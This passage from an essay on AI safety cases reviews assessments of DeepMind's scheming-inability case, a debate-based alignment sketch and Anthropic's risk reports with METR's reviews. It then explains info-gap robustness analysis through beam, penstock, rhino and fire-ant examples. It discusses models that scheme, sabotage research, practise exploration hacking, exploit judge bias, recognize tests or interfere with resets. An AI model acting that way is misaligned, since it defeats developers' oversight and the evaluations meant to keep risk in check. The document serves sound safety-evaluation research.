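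If severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind could be wrong about the model's stealth and still be right that the model is safe. But if that first step is wrong, and a model can cause severe harm without one of the abilities, showing that it lacks that ability proves little.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) challenged that first step in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months, using Assurance 2.0. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft. It had based the first step partly on the premise that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, so the reviewers looked for historical counterexamples.

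In two clear cases, a single bad change to a privileged system got past the ordinary checks without any exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

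Both events were accidents, but they still count against the premise. If checks miss a harmful change that nobody is trying to hide, a schemer could exploit the same weakness. A better objection is that the harm may have been too small to count as severe. DeepMind's safety case does not define "severe", so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than half the dollar threshold. In another paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and by that standard even the CrowdStrike failure is a doubtful counterexample.

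The premise may therefore be true or false depending on where the threshold lies. DeepMind holds that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers reply that without a consensus in society, the developer has to state what scale of harm its safety case covers. They are right at least about margins, because nobody can measure the distance to a threshold that hasn't been specified.

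DeepMind's safety policy calls its capability thresholds for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and for that reason attaches no explicit acceptable-risk criteria to them (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

The reviewers also found moderate support in the test results for the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak confirmation" of the claim that matters, that the model lacks them in actual deployment. They had considered scoring the evidence with likelihood ratios but decided against publishing numbers, because the estimates were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who worked on the scoring found the exercise useful as a discipline, though not for its results.

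On first reading DeepMind's safety case, the reviewers noticed that it treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do. If the ability comes in degrees, a reader needs to know how close the model is to having enough of it to scheme. DeepMind also sets an alert threshold for each capability level it considers critical, and assumes that if a model does not reach the threshold, models developed before the next round of tests will not reach the critical level. But companies are working hard to improve planning and situational awareness because these make AI products more useful. Any margin will shrink as this work succeeds, so the reviewers wanted DeepMind to describe what behavior would invalidate the case.

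DeepMind listed several defeaters for its safety case and expected its conclusion to hold for the near future. Barrett and colleagues point out that it neither quantified the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they held it to the standard of a case that a deployment depended on. They praised it as unusually explicit about its structure and weak points, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

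The assessment by Stelling and colleagues supports that last judgment. They graded the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. One criterion was whether a company spells out the assumptions behind its measures against loss of control. Ten companies scored 10% or less on this criterion. DeepMind scored highest, with 50%, for recognizing that such measures need assumptions, though it did not set them out for particular measures.

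The policies also lacked the numbers that a margin requires. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. None defined the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. None of the policies is as specific as the worked example, in which an invented company sets a limit of 0.08 attacks a year.

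Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice than their scores reflect. Some policies have also changed since then. Anthropic had revised several parts of its policy by August 2026, including the threshold for automated AI research.

### An error rate without a number

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that does not exist yet. It would be somewhat better than humans at AI research and would work inside an AI company, where it might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. Humans could not reliably check its work by themselves, so the developer trains it through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and training rewards them according to the verdict of a simulated human judge. If honesty is the winning strategy, training should make the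 model mostly honest.

In the sketch, the model works in a data center with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It sends out a research paper, and then the developers reset the data center. Training continues throughout. The safety argument is that the model will make errors in at most a small fraction ε of cases, too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues state the assumptions behind this argument clearly enough to trace what happens when each one fails. One assumption is that the model tries out its best strategies in training. A model could instead avoid certain good arguments so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. It might then hold back the arguments that would expose its own false answers, and its success at debate would no longer be good evidence of honesty. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule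 this out and call it a major gap.

They also assume that a dishonest debater cannot win with an *obfuscated argument*, one that contains a flaw neither side can find with a realistic amount of computing. If this is wrong, false answers can survive the debate and the limit on errors no longer holds. They hope that a new form of debate will solve the problem, but it depends on the assumption that small changes in the probabilities fed into the debate do not change its outcome. When this assumption fails, the system gives no answer. That makes the system less useful but not unsafe, so the assumption is not a key one.

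Another assumption is that the human judgments behind the verdicts are good enough. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the model could learn to exploit a consistent bias. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring human error on questions with known answers, but they note that it is hard to know what level of systematic error would be "low enough", which leaves the assumption's breaking point unknown.

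Finally, they assume that a few errors cannot do great harm, so continued training can correct the model before its errors add up. If a single action could be disastrous, correction would come too late, and two of their four main claims would fail.

The last step of the argument would be easy to turn into a margin. Suppose the model takes n actions in a run, each with probability ε of being bad, and needs Z bad actions to carry out effective sabotage. Buhl and colleagues propose to calculate how many bad actions to expect, using probability distributions for ε, n and Z, but they give no values. If n were 1,000, ε 0.1% and Z 10, for example, the model would take one bad action per run on average. The average would reach ten if ε were 1%, ten times the assumed value.

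That breaking point makes the system look safer than it is, because some runs contain more errors than average. At an error rate of 0.5%, halfway to the breaking point, the model averages five errors a run. If errors occur at random, about 3% of runs will still contain ten or more, which is roughly one run a month if there is one run a day. A model would be more dangerous if it could time its errors to do the most damage, and Buhl and colleagues allow for this by assuming that every error has the worst possible effect.

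Z could be wrong too. They point out that continued training may make the model capable enough to succeed with fewer bad actions. If Z fell from ten to five, an error rate of only 0.5% would bring the average number of errors up to Z. Errors could also add up across runs if the model interfered with the resets.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. They left the evidence for two claims blank and described their support for one of them as "mostly a hunch". The blanks at least let readers see unsupported assumptions that a confident paragraph could hide.

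### Graded words and outside reviews

In its risk reports, which cover models it already uses, Anthropic grades many of its claims in words. In the August 2026 report, the company considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all of its behavior. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent a catastrophe.

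The conclusion is much more sensitive to errors in the grade for hidden misalignment than to errors in the other grade. The risk is the chance of such misalignment multiplied by the chance that nothing stops the harm. If "somewhat likely" means, for illustration, a 60% chance that something stops the harm, then the chance that nothing does is 40%. Even if Anthropic were completely wrong and nothing could ever stop the harm, the risk would be only 2.5 times as high. If hidden misalignment were ten times as likely as Anthropic believes, the risk would be ten times as high.

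Anthropic bases that estimate on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, on how it trained the current models, and on its tests for misalignment. Each alone leads it to call hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent.

The result also depends on how likely a reviewer thought misalignment was before seeing the tests. Anthropic's February 2026 report made this starting point explicit in the first claim of its sabotage argument, which concerned "prior expectations". Two reviewers might agree that the test results are ten times as likely from a well-behaved model as from a scheming one. If one starts with a 20% probability of scheming and the other with 2%, they end with 2.4% and 0.2% respectively. If the company will accept no more than 1%, only the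 second reviewer would find the risk acceptable.

A prior has a breaking point like any other assumption. In this example it is about 9%, and anyone whose prior is higher should reject the conclusion. Better evidence would raise the breaking point, but the reviewer who began with 20% would need results about 25 times as likely from a well-behaved model as from a scheming one. Tests that a scheming model could recognize and pass provide much weaker evidence than that. There is also little data for deciding whose prior is better, since nobody has a long record of confirmed schemers and non-schemers. A developer can still report the breaking point so that readers can compare it with their own priors.

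Anthropic describes how its argument might fail. It lists the risks that models recognize tests, that they have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow. It adds that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. These are the right risks to worry about, but to give a margin, Anthropic would also have to state how much stronger the hidden abilities could be before the overall rating had to change.

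Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment very low in its February report and low in its August report, according to The Next Web. These ratings show that the risk went up, but not by how much or how far it still is from being unacceptable.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in that earlier report that its conclusion about two Claude models would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Readers can use this scope to judge when they should stop relying on the conclusion, but not how close the current models are to its limits.

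METR's later reviews have often accepted Anthropic's conclusions while faulting the arguments for them. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis, and that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment results. METR noted some minor misaligned behavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

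In May, METR (2026) was more critical. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also had a structural problem, because it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

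In both reviews, METR's confidence came partly from what happened after release. This is good evidence that the conclusions were right, but a company cannot have it when deciding whether to release a model. Weeks without an incident are also weaker evidence about rare disasters than about common failures. And when a conclusion turns out to be right despite a weak argument, the argument is little help in judging how far to trust the conclusion for the next model.

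METR has since gained more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

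An early warning threshold is meant to leave a margin before real danger, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. The warning is useful only if people can tell roughly when a model crosses the threshold. In this case, two groups with access to much of the same evidence could not be sure whether the models had crossed it.

Readers outside the company have even less information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it described the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can therefore learn that METR considers the risk low, but cannot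 check how different the evidence would have to be for METR to change its mind.

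## How does info-gap analysis measure how wrong an assumption may be?

In info-gap analysis, an analyst starts from the best available estimates, assumes larger and larger errors in them, and finds how large the errors must be before the conclusion could fail. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Israel, first developed the method to study the reliability of structures, and in 2001 he presented it as a general theory of decisions. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, the central question is how wrong the data and models can be while a decision still gives an adequate result. Engineers and conservation biologists have used the method for years. For AI it is still a proposal, since no frontier AI safety case is known to report an info-gap result.

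### A model, a requirement and a growing set

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, introduces the method with the example of a beam supported at each end. An engineer has an estimate of the load on the beam but doesn't know how far the true load could be from the estimate. Ben-Haim uses the term "information gap" for the difference between what the engineer knows and what the engineer would need to know for a fully competent design.

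The analysis has three parts. The *system model* is a formula that converts the load into a bending moment, the turning effect that can break the beam. The *performance requirement* is that this moment stays at or below a critical value. The *uncertainty model* is a family of sets, written U(h), each containing every load that differs from the estimate by no more than h at any point along the beam. At h = 0 the set contains only the estimate, and as h grows, the set adds loads without dropping any.

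The number h is the *horizon of uncertainty*. The engineer doesn't have to know how large it really is, which distinguishes the method from calculations that start with fixed bounds on each quantity. Instead, the engineer works out how large h could be before the beam might fail. This is the *robustness*:

ĥ = max { h : the maximum of R over U(h) ≤ limit }.

Here R is the outcome that must stay within the limit, such as the bending moment of a beam or the risk from an AI system. For a given h, the analyst finds the worst R that any member of the set produces. The robustness is the largest h at which this worst R is still within the limit.

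If the estimated load is q per meter all along a beam of length L, the worst case in U(h) is a load of q + h everywhere. The bending moment is then greatest in the middle of the beam, at (q + h)L²/8. Setting this equal to the critical moment M gives

ĥ = 8M/L² − q.

The first term is the uniform load at which the beam reaches its critical moment, so the robustness is the difference between that load and the estimated load. A shorter or stronger beam is more robust.

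An engineer who uses this method is *satisficing*, which means meeting a requirement instead of looking for the best possible outcome. Ben-Haim (2024), in *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load*, advises designers to meet the limit on vibration and make the design as robust as they can, rather than minimize the vibration itself. This suits a safety case, which has to show that a risk is below a limit, not that it is as small as possible. Satisficing alone would not meet the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Ben-Haim pairs robustness with *opportuneness*, the smallest horizon of uncertainty at which an outcome much better than required becomes possible.

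### How wrong can the company be?

In the worked example, the system model is R = N·u·f, and the requirement is that R stays within the limit of 0.08 added attacks a year. For the uncertainty model, the company can let each estimate be wrong by up to a fraction h of its nominal value. At h = 0.2, for example, the number of attempts N lies between 8 and 12. N, u and f cannot fall below zero, and u and f cannot exceed one.

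Risk increases with all three quantities, so the worst case in U(h) has each of them as high as the set allows:

R = 10(1 + h) × 0.02(1 + h) × 0.05(1 + h) = 0.01(1 + h)³.

This stays within the limit as long as (1 + h)³ ≤ 8, so ĥ = 1. All three quantities can be double their nominal estimates at once. Doubling them gives 20 attempts a year, an evasion rate of 10% and an increase of four percentage points, which puts R exactly at the limit of 0.08.

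This twofold error is the example's *joint margin*, which is how far several assumptions can be wrong at once, in the harmful direction, before the conclusion fails. The margin for any one assumption is much wider. If the other two estimates are right, N can reach 80, u can reach 0.16 or f can reach 0.40, each eight times its nominal value. A safety case that reported only these breaking points would look safer than it is, because two assumptions that were each wrong by only a factor of three would raise the risk ninefold and break the conclusion.

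When the company raised all three estimates by half as a precaution, it was testing a single horizon, h = 0.5. The info-gap calculation increases h until the conclusion fails, so no one has to justify choosing one half. But someone still has to decide whether a robustness of 1 is enough. In Ben-Haim (2016), *Probabilistic Reliability with Info-Gap Uncertainty*, a robustness of 0.2 means that the requirement is sure to hold with errors of up to 20% in every uncertain quantity. Ben-Haim calls deciding whether such a figure is large enough an "important and difficult value judgment". The figure doesn't measure how likely an error of that size is.

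A reader also can't compare the robustness figure freely across problems. One of Ben-Haim's examples is a rigid beam fixed to a springy base, which turns by an angle proportional to the force divided by the stiffness, both of which are uncertain. Stiffness can't fall by more than 100%, and as it approaches zero the beam turns without limit. The beam's robustness is therefore always below 1, however large an angle the engineer will accept. For the AI assistant, a robustness of 1 means that three uncertain estimates can be too low by half.

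### When the riskier option is more robust

Robustness depends on the limit, so analysts usually plot it over a range of limits, which gives a *robustness curve*. For the AI assistant the curve is

ĥ = (limit / 0.01)^(1/3) − 1.

The curve slopes the same way in every info-gap analysis because a stricter limit leaves less room for error. It starts at zero where the limit equals the nominal outcome. If the company promised no more than 0.01 attacks a year, which is its own estimate, any error in the harmful direction would break the promise.

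Ranking two designs by robustness can give a different order from ranking them by nominal prediction only if their robustness curves cross. If one curve lies above the other at every limit, the two rankings agree. Ben-Haim's conclusion that a better nominal prediction is not a good reason to prefer one design to another, since neither has any robustness at its own predicted performance, is therefore too strong as a general rule.

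They do cross if the company considers a second option, a weaker model without safeguards. Everyone who tries to misuse this model gets its help, but the help is worth less. It raises an attempt's chance of success by v = 0.002, a fifth of a percentage point. The nominal risk is

R = N·v = 10 × 0.002 = 0.02,

twice that of the assistant. With errors of up to a fraction h in both estimates, the worst case is 0.02(1 + h)², so the robustness is (limit / 0.02)^(1/2) − 1.

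| Limit (added attacks per year) | Robustness of the assistant with safeguards | Robustness of the weaker model without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 (estimate already over the limit) |
| 0.02 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.16 | 1.52 | 1.83 |
| 0.32 | 2.17 | 3.00 |

The curves cross at the company's limit of 0.08. The assistant has half the estimated risk of the weaker model and is also more robust under a stricter limit, but the weaker model is more robust under a looser one.

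The weaker model has the lower risk when the estimates are far too low, because its safety case relies on fewer of them. If every estimate is too low by a factor of three, the assistant's risk rises 27-fold to 0.27, while the weaker model's rises ninefold to 0.18. The company can therefore choose between the two by judging whether its estimates might be too low by more than a factor of two. If so, the weaker model has the lower worst-case risk.

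Ben-Haim and Cogan, in *Innovations and Info-Gaps*, call a choice like this an innovation dilemma. A new design is expected to perform better than the established one, but engineers know less about it. They advise checking which side of the crossing the requirement falls on, and letting other considerations decide if the requirement is close to the crossing, as it is for this company.

The comparison is fair only if the company knows v about as well as it knows u and f, which is doubtful because a trial would need a great many volunteers to detect an increase of a fifth of a percentage point. If the fractional error in v could be twice that in N, the condition at a limit of 0.08 would be (1 + h)(1 + 2h) ≤ 4. The weaker model's robustness would then fall to 0.69, and the assistant would be the more robust choice.

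### The choice of sets

The robustness of a safety case also depends on how the analyst describes the uncertain quantities. The company could describe its safeguards by the share of attempts they block, 95%, instead of the 5% they miss. The two descriptions contain the same information. But a fractional error in 95% is a much larger error than the same fraction of 5%. If the blocked share can be too high by a fraction h, the evasion rate can reach 1 − 0.95(1 − h), and the condition becomes

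(1 + h)² × (1 + 19h) ≤ 8.

The robustness drops from 1 to about 0.23. It can also rise without any change in the system's safety. If the company multiplied u and f and reported the product, 0.001, as a single estimate, it would have only two uncertain quantities and a robustness of 1.83.

Readers therefore can't interpret a robustness figure without knowing which sets it is based on, and the analyst needs a reason for choosing those sets. Critics have treated this problem as more serious, but engineers can respond in at least one practical way, by comparing the sets with measured errors.

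Kuczkowiak, Cogan and colleagues did this in *Experimental validation of an info-gap uncertainty model for a robustness analysis* with two aluminum plates clamped together along one edge. They attached small weights at random places to create about 30 versions of the structure, and measured how each one vibrated. Their first uncertainty model, which gave the same weight to errors in the natural frequencies, damping and vibration shapes, overstated the robustness. They then used two of the test results to adjust the weights, letting damping vary 25 times as much as the frequencies and the shapes 20 times as much. With these weights, the calculated worst case was at least as bad as the vibrations measured in the other tests. The new model somewhat understated the robustness.

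An AI developer could do something similar with its own record. Suppose its past estimates of the evasion rate had been off by twice as large a fraction as its estimates of the other two quantities. It could then let f be wrong by 2h while N and u are wrong by h. The condition becomes (1 + h)²(1 + 2h) ≤ 8, which gives a robustness of about 0.77. At that point there are about 18 attempts a year, nearly 13% of which evade the safeguards. The developer would need only the relative sizes of its past errors, not an upper bound on future ones. But new attack methods might make f harder to predict than it used to be, in which case the old record would understate how wrong f could be relative to N and u.

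The worst case can lie inside the set rather than at its edge. Kuczkowiak and colleagues also simulated the plates with a force that pushed 30 times a second, close to a natural frequency of 33. The vibration is worst if the true natural frequency is also 30, an error of about 9%. Once h is large enough to include that error, raising it further doesn't change the worst case, whereas in the worked example every increase in h makes the worst case worse. An analyst with a more complicated risk model than the worked example therefore has to search the whole set.

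### Probabilities and curves that may be wrong

Info-gap sets can contain probability distributions or curves as well as single numbers, so an analyst can use the method on a risk model that already uses probabilities.

The simplest way is to keep the form of the distribution and let one of its parameters vary. Ben-Haim considers harmful events that occur independently at an uncertain average rate λ. The chance of at least one in a time T is 1 − e^(−λT), and the requirement is that this chance stays below some critical value. In the worked example λ is R, so the limit of 0.08 attacks a year fixes this critical value. Ben-Haim measures the error in units of s, a rough guess at how far off the estimate is. If the company guesses that its figure of 0.01 is off by about 0.02, then

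ĥ = (0.08 − 0.01) / 0.02 = 3.5.

The true rate could exceed the estimate by 3.5 times the guessed error before the risk passed the limit. A later lecture (Technion, 2025) applies the same definition to the failure probabilities of systems with parts in series or parallel.

The shape of the distribution is often uncertain too, especially at the extremes, where there is little data. Ben-Haim and Cogan give the example of a part whose stiffness varies randomly according to a bell curve. They trust the curve near the middle, but further out they allow its height to be wrong by any fraction up to h, provided that the total probability is still one. The part fails if its stiffness is more than three standard deviations above the average, and the estimated probability of this is 0.00135.

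If the limit on the failure probability is 0.002, the robustness is 0.002/0.00135 − 1, or about 0.48. At a limit of 0.0027, twice the estimate, the robustness jumps to infinity. This happens because the middle of the curve is fixed, so the total probability in the two tails is fixed too. At worst, all of it lies in the upper tail, which doubles the chance of failure. If the analysts are right about the middle of the curve, the risk therefore has a ceiling, however wrong they are about the tails. An AI developer with good data on ordinary users and almost none on the most skilled might use a set like this for the skill of attackers. But the ceiling would be only as reliable as the claim that the data establish how many people fall outside the ordinary range.

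A looser description is a *probability box*, a pair of curves between which the true cumulative distribution must lie. Ferson and Tucker (2008) point out that a series of nested boxes can serve as an info-gap model. The boxes can express doubt about a distribution's parameters, its shape, or how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

The beam example shows how the method handles other kinds of curve. If the engineer suspects a hidden load on the left half only, Ben-Haim lets the load vary there and fixes it on the right. If the engineer knows that the load can vary along the beam only in certain wave patterns, the set of possible loads includes only those patterns. In his comparison, this knowledge substantially raises the beam's calculated robustness, because the set no longer contains the worst loads.

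The same approach would work for the success curve in Clymer and colleagues' uplift model. Suppose trials have measured an attacker's chance of success for up to a month of work, but nobody has tested longer efforts. An analyst could treat the first month as known and let the rest of the curve be wrong by up to a fraction h. If longer efforts account for half of the estimated risk, the worst-case risk is 1 + h/2 times the estimate, instead of 1 + h times. The safety case could then tolerate twice the fractional error it could if the whole curve were in doubt.

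### Penstocks

The closest industrial parallel to an AI risk model may be a set of studies on penstocks, the pipes that carry water under pressure to the turbines of a hydroelectric plant. In these studies, the French electricity company EDF and the research institute FEMTO-ST examined whether a very low estimated probability of failure would remain acceptable if some of the figures used to estimate it were wrong.

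Ajenjo, Ardillon and colleagues (2022), in *Adapted line sampling and neural networks for evaluating the info-gap robustness*, calculate the probability that a pipe which passed a pressure test survives until a given year and then breaks in the next. Six inputs vary at random, including the strength and toughness of the steel. The engineers know some of the inputs' distributions well, but they treat four of the distribution parameters, such as the average loss of thickness to corrosion, as uncertain and let each vary by a fraction h. For ten values of h between 0 and 0.2, they search for the combination of parameters that gives the highest probability of failure.

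The result is a robustness curve. Ajenjo (2022) plots one with worst-case failure probabilities of roughly one in a million to one in 100,000. An operator who has to keep the probability below a certain limit can read from the curve how much error in the four parameters the pipe's safety assessment could tolerate. The probability of failure accounts for variation in steel from one pipe to another, while h separately represents the engineers' ignorance of the true averages.

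Ajenjo and colleagues put much of their work into reducing the computing time. Each point on the curve requires a search, and each step of the search requires a new estimate of a very small probability. They trained two neural networks to help. One predicts whether a given line through the space of possible inputs passes through a region of failure, and the other predicts where it enters and leaves. The networks made the calculation considerably faster while keeping the curve accurate, but they needed 30,000 training samples, which the team says is too many for most applications. The formula in the worked example needs no such search. Computing time would matter for an AI developer only if each evaluation of its risk model required something slow, such as a new simulation.

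The same group also tested how much the results depend on how the uncertainty is described (Ajenjo, Ardillon and colleagues, 2021, *An Info-gap Framework for Comparing Epistemic Uncertainty Models*). In a small mathematical test problem, one quantity can be up to 50% away from its estimate. If the analysts assume nothing more, the worst-case probability of failure is about 11 times what they get by assuming that every value in the range is equally likely. Assuming equal likelihood makes the system appear much safer because it adds information that nobody has.

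Their other test problem was a beam under several forces. A positive correlation between two of the forces hardly changed the results, because intervals alone already include the case where both forces are at their highest. A negative correlation rules that case out, so it narrowed the range of failure probabilities. In a safety case, then, a developer who wants credit for claiming that two assumptions are unlikely to fail together has to provide evidence for that claim.

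### Rhinos and fire ants

Conservation biologists have used the method to choose between options, often with estimates as rough as those in an AI risk model. In 1987 an analysis of how to save the Sumatran rhino favored captive breeding, which had the highest expected value. Conservationists tried it, but it failed to increase the number of rhinos, and capturing wild animals harmed at least some populations.

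In *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*, Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005) revisited a simplified version of the decision, comparing three options: captive breeding, a new reserve and moving the animals elsewhere. For each option, they estimated the chance that a population would survive for 30 years if its main threat were poaching, loss of habitat, disease or "demographic accidents", the chance events that can wipe out a small population. They also estimated how likely each threat was to be the main one. On average, the chance of survival was 19.5% with captive breeding, 14% with a new reserve and 9.5% with relocation.

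Captive breeding ranks first on the original estimates, but almost half of its value comes from a 90% chance of survival if the threat is poaching, which has a probability of only 10%. It offers a 1% chance of survival against demographic accidents, the most likely threat. Regan and colleagues let all the estimates be wrong by a fraction h, with the probabilities of the threats still adding up to one. They report that the new reserve overtakes captive breeding at an h of about 0.15, and that captive breeding becomes the worst of the three options beyond 0.4.

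Their table and formulas actually give later crossings. In the worst case, demographic accidents become more likely by a fraction h, while the other threats and all the chances of survival fall by the same fraction. The expected chance of survival is then

(1 − h) × [0.19(1 − h) + 0.005(1 + h)] for captive breeding, and

(1 − h) × [0.095(1 − h) + 0.045(1 + h)] for the new reserve.

These are equal at an h of about 0.41. Captive breeding falls behind relocation only at about 0.71. The crossings occur in the same order as in the published graph, but captive breeding tolerates much larger errors than Regan and colleagues suggest, which weakens the argument against it.

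Regan and colleagues assigned the chances of survival subjectively, as an illustration, so their study can't show that info-gap analysis would have prevented the mistake. They list several reasons why the original decision may have turned out badly. The estimates may have been wrong, but the analysis may also have left out a relevant threat or treated threats as separate when they occurred together. Varying the numbers in the table, as the info-gap analysis does, could have helped only with wrong estimates, because the other problems lie in the structural assumptions.

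Burgman, Wintle and colleagues (2010), in *Reconciling uncertain costs and benefits in Bayes nets for invasive species management*, applied info-gap analysis to a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Some AI risk models also take this form. The paper's network describes the search for nests of red imported fire ants around Brisbane, Australia. A map has a 90% chance of leading a team to the right place. The team's chance of finding the nest depends on how hard it searches, and the chance of eradication depends on whether it finds the nest and how it treats the site. Much of this information came from experts at a workshop.

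Burgman and colleagues compared high, moderate and low search effort. When they ignored costs, the best estimates favored high effort, with an expected utility of 67 out of 100, against 46 for moderate effort and 27 for low. The ranking was the same at every level of error, so the info-gap analysis gave the managers a reason to trust the choice that the best estimates already favored.

The order reversed when Burgman and colleagues divided the benefits by the cost of searching. Low effort then had the best ratio, at 0.86, followed by moderate effort at 0.78 and high effort at 0.67. But low effort fell behind moderate effort once the estimates could be wrong by more than about 8%, and moderate fell behind high at about 22%. Beyond an error of about 10%, the three curves were so close that they considered the options equivalent. They thought it "wishful thinking" to expect expert guesses like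 these to be accurate to within 10%, so they rejected low effort, even though it had the best ratio under the best estimates.

That judgment was easy because the curves crossed at a small error. The curves for the AI company's two options cross at an error of 100%, so it would be much harder to judge whether the actual error is above or below the crossing.

The fire-ant network was also small enough for the team to try every combination of high and low values. The number of combinations doubles with each uncertain probability, so 10 probabilities give about 1,000 combinations and 30 give about a billion. Burgman and colleagues note that larger problems need a mathematical solution, and they leave open how to find one for large networks in general. A developer with a detailed risk model would have to find such a solution or first work out which of the model's inputs matter enough to include.

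## Do the criticisms of info-gap analysis hold?

The main criticisms of info-gap analysis are mostly right about the mathematics, but how much they matter depends on the use. Conservation biologists have used the method to choose between options, such as captive breeding and a new reserve for the Sumatran rhino. In a safety case, a developer would more often use it to report the margin of a single system, and several objections that are serious when choosing between options matter little for that purpose.

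Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher at the University of Melbourne, is the most persistent critic of info-gap analysis. He has argued since 2006 that the method searches only near an estimate that may be badly wrong, and that it is a special case of a much older model.

### A search around one estimate

Ben-Haim offers info-gap theory for severe uncertainty, in which the best estimate may be little better than a guess. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, objects that the calculation still starts from that estimate, works outward and stops at the first failure. He proves that the width of the full range of possibilities doesn't affect the robustness, provided the range extends at least slightly beyond the point where the search stops. In the worked example, the search stops when all three quantities have doubled and the evasion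 rate f is 10%. The company would report a robustness of 1 whether it thought f could never exceed 20% or could reach 100%.

The result also depends on where the search starts. If the company had estimated f at 0.10 instead of 0.05, the nominal risk would be 0.02 and the condition would be 0.02(1 + h)³ ≤ 0.08. The robustness would then be

ĥ = 4^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.59

instead of 1, although the assistant itself is the same. A red team that worked for a month instead of two days could easily change the estimate by this much.

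Sniedovich shows the same effect with a simplified version of an investment problem from Ben-Haim's book. An investor divides a budget between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the best estimates of the assets' future values are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% of the money into the first. If both estimates are 20, the most robust choice is an even split, and its robustness is almost twice as high. As the first estimate rises from 10 to 20 and the second falls from 20 to 10, the recommended share of the first asset rises from zero to 100%. An investor who can only guess at the two values therefore has no reliable way to find the best split.

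This is a serious problem for choosing between options. At the limit of 0.08, the AI assistant and the weaker model without safeguards are equally robust. Raising the company's estimate of f to 0.10 makes the weaker model more robust, while lowering it to 0.025 makes the assistant more robust.

Even with good estimates, a local search can favor an option that fails badly far from those estimates. Suppose the limit is 0.04, so the assistant's robustness is 0.59 and the weaker model's is 0.41. Now suppose somebody publishes a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards completely, so f rises to 1, while the other estimates turn out to be right. The assistant's risk is 10 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.2, five times the limit. The weaker model has no safeguards to lose, so its risk stays at 0.02, half the limit. The assistant ranks first because the calculation covers moderate errors in all the estimates at once,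 whereas the jailbreak produces an enormous error in one of them.

Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, denies that the theory is local. He replies that all methods of this kind start from the analyst's models and measure how much error the decision can tolerate, and that greater robustness justifies confidence over a wider range around the estimates. This answers Sniedovich only if the robustness is large compared with the errors that could occur, and the calculation cannot show whether it is. The jailbreak, for example, multiplied f by 20, a far larger error than a robustness of 0.59 covers.

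Sniedovich would rather have analysts examine the whole range of possibilities, as researchers do in robust optimization, but this requires knowing where the range ends. In the worked example, f can be anything up to 1, and the conclusion fails at values well below that. The number of attempts has no obvious upper bound, so the worst conceivable risk is unlimited for almost any useful system. Sniedovich himself describes worst-case reasoning as extremely conservative and liable to produce costly overprotection. Ben-Haim recommends such reasoning only where analysts can specify a meaningful worst case.

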